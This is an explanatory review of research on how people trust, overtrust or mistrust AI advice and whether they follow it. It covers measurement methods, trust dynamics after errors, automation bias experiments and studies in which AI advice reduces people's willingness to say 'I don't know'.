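# Overtrust, mistrust and whether people follow AI instructions

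## What trust, overtrust, mistrust and compliance mean, and how they are measured

People take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) about diagnoses, loans, computer code and everyday questions, and in many of these settings a person still makes the final decision. That person can err by accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. The usual explanation is that people trust the system too much in the first case and too little in the second. There are two main alternative explanations. One is that people accept an answer because it is there, whatever they think of its source. The other is that they weigh the advice against their confidence in their own answer and the effort of checking.

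Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, saw overtrust and mistrust in autopilots and factory controllers before modern AI. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much of the later work builds on, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

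### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Following advice is a behaviour. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a nurse who has seen a dosing program get ten doses right believes it is accurate (belief), feels she can count on it (attitude), plans to use it on her next shift (intention) and accepts the dose it gives (behaviour).

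Trust does not always determine whether people follow a system. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Someone with little trust in a system may also follow it because the deadline is in five minutes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following a system when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision.

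Researchers define trust differently. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) defines it as a willingness to rely on an AI, which is closer to an intention. Others count accepting advice as "demonstrated trust", according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments. That definition makes it impossible to test the usual explanation that people follow an AI's advice because they trust it, since following the advice already counts as trust.

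### Too much trust, too little, and justified distrust

Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds this "overtrust" and trust that falls short "distrust", though others call the latter "undertrust". "Mistrust" is a safer label for trust that falls short, because "distrust" also means expecting a system to fail or do harm, and that expectation can be correct, as when a doctor expects a model trained on adult X-rays to misread an infant's.

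Peters and Scharlau treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so one person can be high on both. Such a person often uses the AI and often double-checks it. A single scale from low to high trust cannot represent this combination.

A user's trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for each task. Suppose a chatbot is right about grammar 95% of the time and about arithmetic 60% of the time. A user who treats it as right about 78% of the time on everything trusts it too little on grammar and too much on arithmetic. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how well trust distinguishes between a system's functions, and the related term "resolution" for how far trust moves when the system's capability changes.

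Trust and capability are also seldom measured on the same scale. A 7 out of 10 on a trust questionnaire, for example, is not a prediction of 70% accuracy. Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, which assumes a shared scale. Without one, a study can show fairly easily that one group trusts an AI more than another does, but it is much harder to show that either group trusts it too much. Asking people to estimate the AI's accuracy as a percentage helps, although such an estimate is strictly a belief, which comes one step before trust in the chain.

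### Misuse, disuse, compliance and reliance

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See link these behaviours to attitudes, saying that overtrust *may* lead to misuse and too little trust *may* lead to disuse.

Disuse can occur without mistrust, as Parasuraman and Riley's main example of its causes shows. Operators commonly abandon alarms that go off falsely. False alarms are often frequent because designers ignored how rare the real danger is. Suppose one case in a thousand is a real fault, and a detector catches 99% of real faults but wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases. Out of 100,000 cases it gives 99 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in fifty is real. An operator who expects the next alarm to be false is well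 calibrated, so mistrust is not the cause if they ignore it, though ignoring it may still be a serious mistake.

Research on alarms also divides following into compliance and reliance. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while no alert sounds. Leaving the building when the smoke alarm goes off is compliance, and sleeping while it is silent is reliance. One can fall without the other, since false alarms give people a reason to comply less and missed fires give them a reason to rely less.

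A chatbot answers whenever someone asks, so its silence rarely means anything, and using its answer is compliance in the strict sense. *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers* (Gardella, Bolton and Riggs, 2026) uses the term this way for people accepting AI-written code. Most studies of AI advice instead use "reliance" for both behaviours. Schoeffer and colleagues use it to cover both adhering to a recommendation and overriding it. The standard names for the two errors come from this looser usage. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

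### Measuring the attitude

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. Gardella and colleagues gave 27 novice programmers a questionnaire about GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. They adapted the questionnaire from a scale that the psychologist Bonnie Muir developed for industrial automation. Participants answered each item on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after each 20-minute block of programming with the tool.

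| Item | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Competence | Confidence in Copilot "to help you solve problems with code" |
| Predictability | Confidence in Copilot "to behave predictably" |
| Dependability | Confidence in Copilot "to help you avoid errors and bugs" |
| Faith | Confidence in Copilot's help with future programming, given continued access |
| Overall trust | How trustworthy Copilot is, meaning useful and effective enough to rely on |

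The answers were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90). Scores were also stable, correlating at 0.93 between two sittings with no new experience of the tool. These figures show that the scale measures something consistent about a person, but not that it affects how the person behaves.

Peters and Scharlau asked only two questions, one about how much participants trusted the AI's advice and one about how much they distrusted it, each answered on a seven-point scale. Researchers can repeat such short questions during a task without spoiling it, but each participant has to decide what "trust" means. A third kind of question is about intentions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) records "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to rely on a system for later decisions. This is also self-reported, so it can't replace observing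 what people do. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* argues that neither self-reports nor counts of acceptance are sufficient, and tries visual attention to correct and incorrect AI classifications as a further indicator.

### Measuring the behaviour

To know whether advice changed someone's mind, a researcher needs to know what the person thought beforehand. In most experiments, the participant therefore answers alone, sees the AI's answer, then answers again. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. The alternative is to show the task and the advice together. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this because many real jobs work that way, and because people may stick to their first answer.

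The drawback is that researchers can't see an individual change their mind. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a control group. Suppose 40 out of 100 people working alone disagree with the AI on a question, but only 30 out of 100 who see its advice do. The advice has then moved 10 of the 40 people who would otherwise have disagreed, a following rate of 25%.

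The crudest behavioural measure is the acceptance rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's, which includes answers people would have given anyway. The switch rate excludes these by measuring the share of *disagreements* in which a person drops their own answer for the AI's. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, 131 people sorted images alone and then sorted the same images in a second session with advice from a mock AI. Their final answers matched the advice 77% of the time, but when their earlier answer had differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's 61% of the time. (Two of the paper's tables have the switch columns reversed; these figures follow the breakdown that agrees with its text.) Even 61% may overstate the AI's influence, because someone who is guessing will sometimes change their answer between sessions without any advice.

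Neither rate depends on whether the advice was correct. To account for this, researchers sort disagreements by who was right. In a task with two possible answers, this gives four outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) labels as follows.

| First answer | AI's advice | Person switches | Person stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |

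Incorrect self-reliance is another term for under-reliance. The table leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the AI, because nobody can tell from them whether the advice had any influence. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, includes these cases. It counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake alone. The two conventions can give different figures. Peters and Scharlau's participants ended up agreeing with 45% of the wrong advice, but switched to it in only 35% of the cases where they had first disagreed. Readers therefore need to know which convention each study used before comparing over-reliance figures.

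Outside the laboratory there is often no first answer and no known correct answer. Gardella and colleagues counted how often participants used Copilot's built-in buttons and commands for accepting code. They also object to the common practice of calling it over-reliance when programmers accept a lot of code without reading it. If the code works, the programmer took a risk that did no harm. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to label how people replied to real chatbot answers. Of about 369,000 replies to answers that users could have checked, 29% asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The rest carried on, though some of those users may have checked the answer elsewhere, which a transcript doesn't record.

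Numerical estimates need a different measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice. If someone values a flat at £300,000, sees an AI valuation of £400,000 and settles on £340,000, they have moved £40,000 of a possible £100,000, a weight of 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Averages can also mislead, because a group with a mean of 0.5 may consist of people who all move halfway to the advice, or of half who ignore the AI and half who copy it.

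### Telling good advice from bad

Two people can make equally many errors for different reasons. One accepts nearly everything, and the other is choosy but chooses badly. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal. The hit rate is the share of correct advice a person follows, the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they follow, and both cover only cases where the person first disagreed. Two numbers then come out:

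d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well a person can tell good advice from bad. It is zero for anyone who follows both equally often, however often that is. The second, c, measures general reluctance to follow advice. It is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it.

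Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted 34% of the correct advice they had disagreed with and 20% of the wrong advice. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people were weak at telling correct advice from wrong and quite reluctant to adopt either. Peters and Scharlau's participants switched to 74% of correct and 35% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.1. The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but the comparison shows that both measures can vary. According to the usual explanation, trust mostly affects c. Someone who trusts an AI more will be readier to accept its advice, whether correct or wrong, and it is not obvious why that should help them spot the wrong advice.

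### From following to accuracy

How much this matters depends on how often the final answer is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy when working alone. Let *f_c* be the rate at which the person replaces their own answer with the AI's when the AI's is correct, and *f_w* the rate when it is wrong.

The AI is right in a share *a* of cases. There the person succeeds by following (*f_c*), or by not following and finding the answer unaided, which happens at a rate of (1 − *f_c*)*h*. In the remaining 1 − *a* of cases the AI is wrong and following it guarantees an error, so the person succeeds only by declining the advice and then getting the answer right, at a rate of (1 − *f_w*)*h*. Together:

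accuracy = a[f_c + (1 − f_c)h] + (1 − a)(1 − f_w)h

Berger and colleagues use the same formula in expanded form. It assumes that *h* is the same whether the AI is right or wrong.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right half the time. If the person follows 95% of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.8 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 78.5%. The table adds three other people with the same AI and the same skill.

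| Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.6 | 78.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 | 83% |
| 78% | 78% | 0 | −0.8 | 73.4% |

The first person accepts 19 out of every 20 wrong answers, which looks like clear overtrust, but still scores more than 22 points higher than the sceptic in the second row. For anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, the formula simplifies to *h* + *f*(*a* − *h*), where *f* is the single rate at which they follow advice. Following more often then raises accuracy as long as the AI is more accurate than the person. Schoeffer makes the same point about adhering "blindly" in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*. For an expert who is right 90% of the time alone, following more often lowers accuracy, from 88% when they follow 20% of the advice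 to 80.5% when they follow 95%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people with a benchmark, the result of optimally combining the person's own prediction with the AI's. In the worked example, the best policy for someone who knows only the two answers is to side with the AI every time, which scores 80%. By that standard, the person who follows 95% of the advice follows slightly too little of it. The person in the third row beats the benchmark, so they must have some other information about when the AI is wrong.

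That person follows 78% of the advice overall (0.8 × 90% plus 0.2 × 30%), as often as the person in the last row, but scores almost ten points higher. Accuracy can differ even more between people who follow advice equally often. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. The person's accuracy is 100% if they override only the AI's mistakes and 33.3% if they override only its correct answers.

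The assumption about *h* somewhat overstates how well people do, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for humans too. Berger and colleagues' pooled figures imply that unaided people were right about 73% of the time when the AI was right and about 57% of the time when it was wrong. If the person in the third row were still right half the time overall, but 55% of the time when the AI is right and only 30% when it is wrong, their score would drop from 83% to 80.6%, barely better than copying the AI every time.

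A following rate alone cannot show overtrust. Someone who accepts 95% of an AI's advice may think it is almost never wrong, or may correctly think that it is right 80% of the time and that their own answers are right only half the time. Their behaviour would be the same in either case, so only a separate measure of what they think of the AI could distinguish the two beliefs.

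## The view that trust decides whether people follow an AI

People use machines partly to save themselves work, so they cannot check everything a machine does. Lee and See argue that people fall back on trust instead. When a system is too complex to understand fully, this general attitude towards it influences how much they rely on it. They add that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review also titled *Trust in automation*, go slightly further, writing that trust "often determines" whether operators are willing to rely on automation.

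### Ideas from trust between people

The tradition took its first ideas from research on human relationships. In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines grows through stages like those researchers had described in couples. At first, people trust a partner because they can predict what the partner will do. Later they see the partner as dependable, and eventually they have faith, which extends to situations that have not come up yet. The predictability, dependability and faith items in the Copilot questionnaire reflect these stages.

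The other main source is Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 theory of trust in organisations. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, even without being able to monitor or control that party. In their theory, trust rests on the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. A machine has no motives, so Lee and See use three related terms: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Someone might trust a medical chatbot because its past answers were right, because its reasoning looks sound, or because a hospital commissioned it for this job.

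Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which is one step closer to behaviour than the attitude in Lee and See's definition. A questionnaire about willingness should therefore more easily predict whether people follow an AI. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver's willingness to take the route that a navigation system suggests.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested Muir's theory on people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could leave a task to the automation or do it by hand. Trust and use were highly correlated, with operators using the automation they trusted and taking over from the automation they distrusted. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did no harm to the plant's output. Distrust of one function also spread to other functions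 of the same component, but not to independent components. This supports the view, because it suggests that the ratings reflected opinions of particular machines and not just a general mood about automation.

Faith mattered early and predictability late, the reverse of the order of stages Muir had proposed. Lee and See attribute this to operators having read what the automation was for before they saw it work. FORRT, whose atlas tracks attempts to repeat published studies, lists a 2021 replication of the experiment as failed. In that replication, dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust, and participants used automatic control more often than the original operators had. The basis of trust in a machine is therefore less certain than the original study suggested.

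### The cycle of trust, following and performance

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. The nurse with the dosing program starts with some trust in it, perhaps from what colleagues have told her. Her trust affects whether she accepts the program's next dose and how carefully she checks it. The dose she gives then turns out well or badly. What she sees of the result changes her beliefs about the program, and so how much she trusts it when the next patient arrives.

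The loop can reinforce either trust or distrust. If she accepts the doses and they work, her trust grows. She may then check less, as Muir and Moray's operators did with automation they trusted, and miss the occasional fault that should have lowered her trust. If she distrusts the program and stops using it, she sees none of its successes, so her trust cannot recover. Lee and See infer that a small difference in initial trust can lead one person to use a system all the time and another to abandon it.

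The second trap depends on whether people can watch a system without relying on it. An operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about its automatic controller. A doctor whose screen always shows an AI's diagnosis can see how often it is right, even if she doesn't follow it. A chatbot is more like the pump controller, since someone who stops asking it questions no longer sees its answers.

Trust also takes time to change. Lee and See report that a fault has its largest effect at once and a fading effect afterwards, which a first-order differential equation can describe. A simple step-by-step version is:

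new trust = old trust + r × (latest outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how fast trust adjusts. With *r* at 0.2, one error lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.64, and three correct answers in a row raise it to about 0.82. According to Lee and See, a time-series model of this general kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance in an experiment by Lee and Moray. Some of that fit may come from operators' tendency to keep doing what they have been doing.

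Other findings in Lee and See's review do not fit such a smooth formula. A system's worst behaviour affects trust more than its average behaviour. If a system starts out unreliable and then improves, operators trust it less than its later performance warrants. A small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large constant one, because operators can learn to correct for a constant error.

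### Layers of trust

Two people can watch the same system make the same error and then trust it to different degrees. Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed 127 studies published between 2002 and 2013, explain this by dividing trust into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Zhang and colleagues list culture, age, gender and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and perceived risk, both of which Pearson and colleagues (2016) examined. Learned trust comes from experience with the system and from what a person has heard about it before using it. The nurse may be wary of computers in general, trust the dosing program more on a hectic night, and trust it less after it gets a child's dose wrong.

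A person's disposition to trust should matter most at the start, when they have little other information, and less as they gain experience. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) partly supports this. In studies that measured correlations, features of the automation had an average correlation with trust of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for features of the person. In studies that compared groups, however, the effects were similar, at 0.53 standard deviations for features of the automation and 0.49 for features of the person.

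A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make people careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. If so, a high score on a general trust questionnaire is not a sign of overtrust.

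Most early studies measured trust once, at the end of the experiment. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) criticises this "snapshot" approach because it misses how trust rises and falls during use. A single rating also cannot separate the trust people bring to a system from the trust they develop by using it. A score of 6 out of 10 could come from a sceptic whose trust has risen or an enthusiast whose trust has fallen, and the two may react differently to the next error.

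### How the timing and severity of errors change trust

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested the last step of the cycle, in which people revise their trust after seeing how the AI performs. They showed 364 people 14 images each, with labels from a simulated AI. Participants played either a military operator looking for threats or a moderator protecting teenagers on social media. They said whether they agreed with each label and then saw the correct one.

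The AI made either no errors or one, which was always a false alarm about something harmless. The error came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or mild, as rated by a separate group of 117 people. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

| Severity condition | No error | Error first | Error at random point | Error last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
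| Mild | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

Severe errors lowered trust, most of all when they came last, while mild errors had little effect wherever they came. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Everyone who saw an error saw an AI that got 13 out of 14 answers right, so accuracy alone cannot explain these differences.

Trusting an AI less after a severe error can be reasonable, since some errors damage a person's goals more than others. The effect of timing is harder to justify. An error on the first image is as much evidence about the AI's accuracy as an error on the last, unless the AI is getting worse.

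The formula above does predict that recent errors will weigh more. With *r* at 0.2, an error on the first of 14 images would have only about a twentieth of the effect of an error on the last. But an early severe error lowered trust by 0.42 points compared with no error, and a late one by 0.68, so more than half of the effect remained after 13 correct answers. To match that result, *r* would have to be about 0.04, which would mean that trust recovers very slowly from a bad start.

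These estimates are rough. The two groups in the "no error" column both saw a perfect AI, yet their ratings differ by 0.14, presumably by chance. When Freel and colleagues left out the no-error groups, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that late severe errors are especially damaging weakened (p = 0.08). Their direct test found no significant difference between military and social media settings (p = 0.58), although they conclude that late severe errors do more harm in military settings, where the drop was 0.85 points, than on social media, where it was 0.55 and not statistically significant.

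### Trust before each decision

Freel and colleagues analysed trust but not whether people followed the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tracked the whole cycle of trust and following, with people rating their trust after every decision.

Each participant answered 30 problems twice, before and after seeing the AI's answer and stated confidence. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. Srinivasan and Thomason compared each rating with what the participant did on the next problem, so the rating could not be a reaction to the choice it was meant to predict.

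In one task, laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two possible answers, and they got 67% right without help. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients, and they got 74% right alone. The AI was a simulation that was right 71% of the time, with confidence figures that matched its accuracy. A second group of laypeople worked with an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time. Each group of laypeople had 30 participants, and there were 20 doctors.

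| Measure, when the person first disagreed with the AI | Correlation with trust across the three settings |
|---|---|
| Switch rate | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Over-reliance | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Under-reliance | −0.90 to −0.74 |

Participants with higher trust switched to the AI's answer more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, as would be expected if trust changes people's general readiness to accept advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

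Srinivasan and Thomason computed these correlations across groups of interactions, not across people or single decisions. They pooled all the disagreements in a setting, grouped them by the trust level the participant had last reported, and calculated the rates for each group. They then correlated those rates, at most 11 of them, with the trust levels, giving larger groups more weight.

Averaging in this way removes most of the variation between individual decisions, which makes the correlations look much stronger. Suppose the switch rate rises steadily from 25% at a trust of 0 to 65% at a trust of 10, with equally many decisions at each level. The correlation across the 11 groups would be a perfect 1.0, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only about 0.25, because even at the highest trust people would reject the advice 35% of the time. Pooling also mixes two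 patterns, since a person may follow advice more often as their own trust rises, or trusting people may follow it more often than sceptical people throughout. The correlations show a clear trend, but not how well a trust rating predicts what a given person will do.

### Help that depends on the level of trust

If extreme trust leads to errors, an AI might prevent some of them by behaving differently when a user's trust is very high or very low. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with new groups of participants, some of whom received extra help only at those moments. The AI added a short explanation supporting its answer when trust was 4 or lower, and gave reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In other versions, the interface added only a ten-second delay.

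| Help | Given when trust was | Effect at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation supporting the AI's answer | Low | Under-reliance fell 13–31%; accuracy rose 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | High | Over-reliance fell 10–23%; accuracy rose 8–20% |
| "AI is thinking" message before the answer | Low | No clear benefit |
| Forced pause before the final decision | High | Fewer reliance errors; accuracy rose |

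Giving explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. Among laypeople with the overconfident AI, constant counter-explanations led to worse results than no explanation when trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see supporting explanations every time meet many misleading ones and stop believing them. Giving supporting explanations when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high produced the best overall accuracy in both settings where they tried the combination.

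A test with a real language model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, had similar results on the science questions. Under-reliance fell from 65% to 44% when trust was low, and over-reliance fell from 56% to 42% when trust was high. Accuracy at these moments rose from 58% to 68%.

The experiments show that a trust rating can identify moments when people are likely to make mistakes. They are weaker evidence that trust causes the mistakes, because the interventions weren't designed to change trust. They gave people more information about the problem or more time to think, and either might help a person who was about to err for a reason other than trust. The help could also change later trust ratings, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may involve different people and problems. But accuracy also generally improved when Srinivasan and Thomason counted every disagreement, though by less in the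 counter-explanation experiment, so these differences are unlikely to account for the whole gain.

The participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. Even so, the AI's record explained only part of their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of predicting trust ratings from the interaction history, including a running average much like the formula above. For new participants, the correlations between predicted and actual ratings were between 0.25 and 0.51. Much of the remaining variation may come from dispositional and situational trust, which a record of right and wrong answers leaves out.

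### What the view predicts

If trust decides whether people follow an AI, people who trust it more should follow it more, and the same person should follow it more as their trust rises. This should be true whether the advice is right or wrong. Some studies find only weak links between stated trust and following, which is hard to reconcile with this prediction unless the questionnaires measure trust badly or other pressures mask its effect.

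If this view is right, correcting people's trust should also correct their behaviour. Learning an AI's true error rate should lead people who overestimate the AI to trust it less and accept fewer wrong answers, and lead people who underestimate it to trust it more and reject fewer right ones. Researchers can test this with warnings and disclosures of an AI's limits if they measure both trust and following. A warning that lowered trust but left following unchanged would count against the view, as would a pause that reduced following without changing trust.

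## The view that people follow a ready answer whether or not they trust it

A nurse may accept a dosing program's figure because she has found the program reliable, or because the figure is already on the screen and entering it finishes the job. In the second case, she never asks herself how much she trusts the program. She might later rate her trust as 6 out of 10 for a researcher, but that opinion didn't affect her decision to accept the figure.

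If many people follow an answer simply because it is ready, they will follow systems they rate poorly, and unrequested advice will sway them about as much as advice they asked for. Giving them a reason to stop and think should also change their behaviour, even if they learn nothing new about the system.

### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed this idea in the 1990s, in research on pilots and cockpit computers. They called it automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other available evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two errors that follow from it. A commission error is obeying an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A pharmacist makes a commission error by dispensing the wrong drug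 because the software suggested it, and an omission error by overlooking a dangerous interaction because no warning appeared.

In one experiment, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned the students with the aid that it made mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right.

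The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked an average of 0.18. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six.

Overtrust does not easily explain this. On average, the students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also knew that the gauges on the same screen were never wrong.

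The students' opinions of the aid may still have mattered. Those who thought it had given more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), as the trust view predicts. (This follows the labels in the report's table; its text describes the correlation the other way round.) But the students gave these estimates afterwards, and anyone who checked the gauges would have both noticed more wrong instructions and obeyed fewer of them. Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with feeling that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map.

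A second experiment tested some remedies on 144 students. Telling them they *must* verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce commission errors, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or giving the pilot a co-pilot. Teaching students about the two types of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. None of these remedies reduced omission errors.

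In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in a simulator. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, although the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to remember cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. People's accounts of why they followed a machine may therefore be unreliable, which is a problem for any questionnaire about trust.

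### How a ready answer could replace judgement

The simplest explanation is that accepting an answer saves people the work of checking it. The students in Skitka's study had a joystick task that needed constant attention, so each look at a gauge took attention away from that task.

For people who already have an answer, however, ignoring the AI's advice takes less effort than considering it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people AI help with a series of personal finance decisions. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the series went on, even though all of it was appropriate. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the burden of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement.

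Fluent wording may also matter. A chatbot can state a guess as confidently as a fact, so people don't get the usual signs that an adviser is unsure. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that a conversation with a language model changed people's answers much more than a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A". If having an answer were enough, the hint should have worked about as well. But a conversation also contains arguments, so people may have been persuaded by bad arguments rather than following the chatbot without thinking.

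A third possibility is that an AI's suggestion affects whether people answer at all. Someone facing a quiz question has to decide what the answer might be and whether they are sure enough to give it. A suggestion could lower the confidence they require, or it could make them feel surer without changing that requirement, which is closer to what the trust view would predict.

### Five experiments on saying "I don't know"

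Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI affects this decision. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

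In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used its recorded answers. Participants in experiments 1 to 3 saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, while in experiment 4 it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

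| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer: without AI → with AI | Answered correctly: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live AI, on request) | No | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b (recorded AI, on request) | No | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2 (on request, confidence rated) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 (on request, reminders of stakes) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
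| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 (shown automatically) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". When no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI, a drop of about two-thirds. If people had used the AI only on questions they would otherwise have left blank, they would have lost no correct answers. They therefore also gave wrong answers with AI to questions they could have answered correctly alone.

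People with AI were also more confident in experiment 2. When no money was at stake, they rated their confidence at an average of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. Some of the low ratings may have come from people who declined to answer, but that was only 17% of unaided responses. Even if all of those were rated zero, the remaining answers would average only about 36.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less certainty before they respond when a fluent answer is available. But people with AI also reported feeling much surer, which could by itself explain why they answered more often, even if they needed as much certainty as people without AI.

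Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. Without stakes, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell by 30 percentage points when they had to request the advice and by 33 when it appeared automatically. Asking an AI for advice can itself be a sign of trust, but nobody asked in experiment 4, so a tendency for trusting people to seek more advice cannot explain the result.

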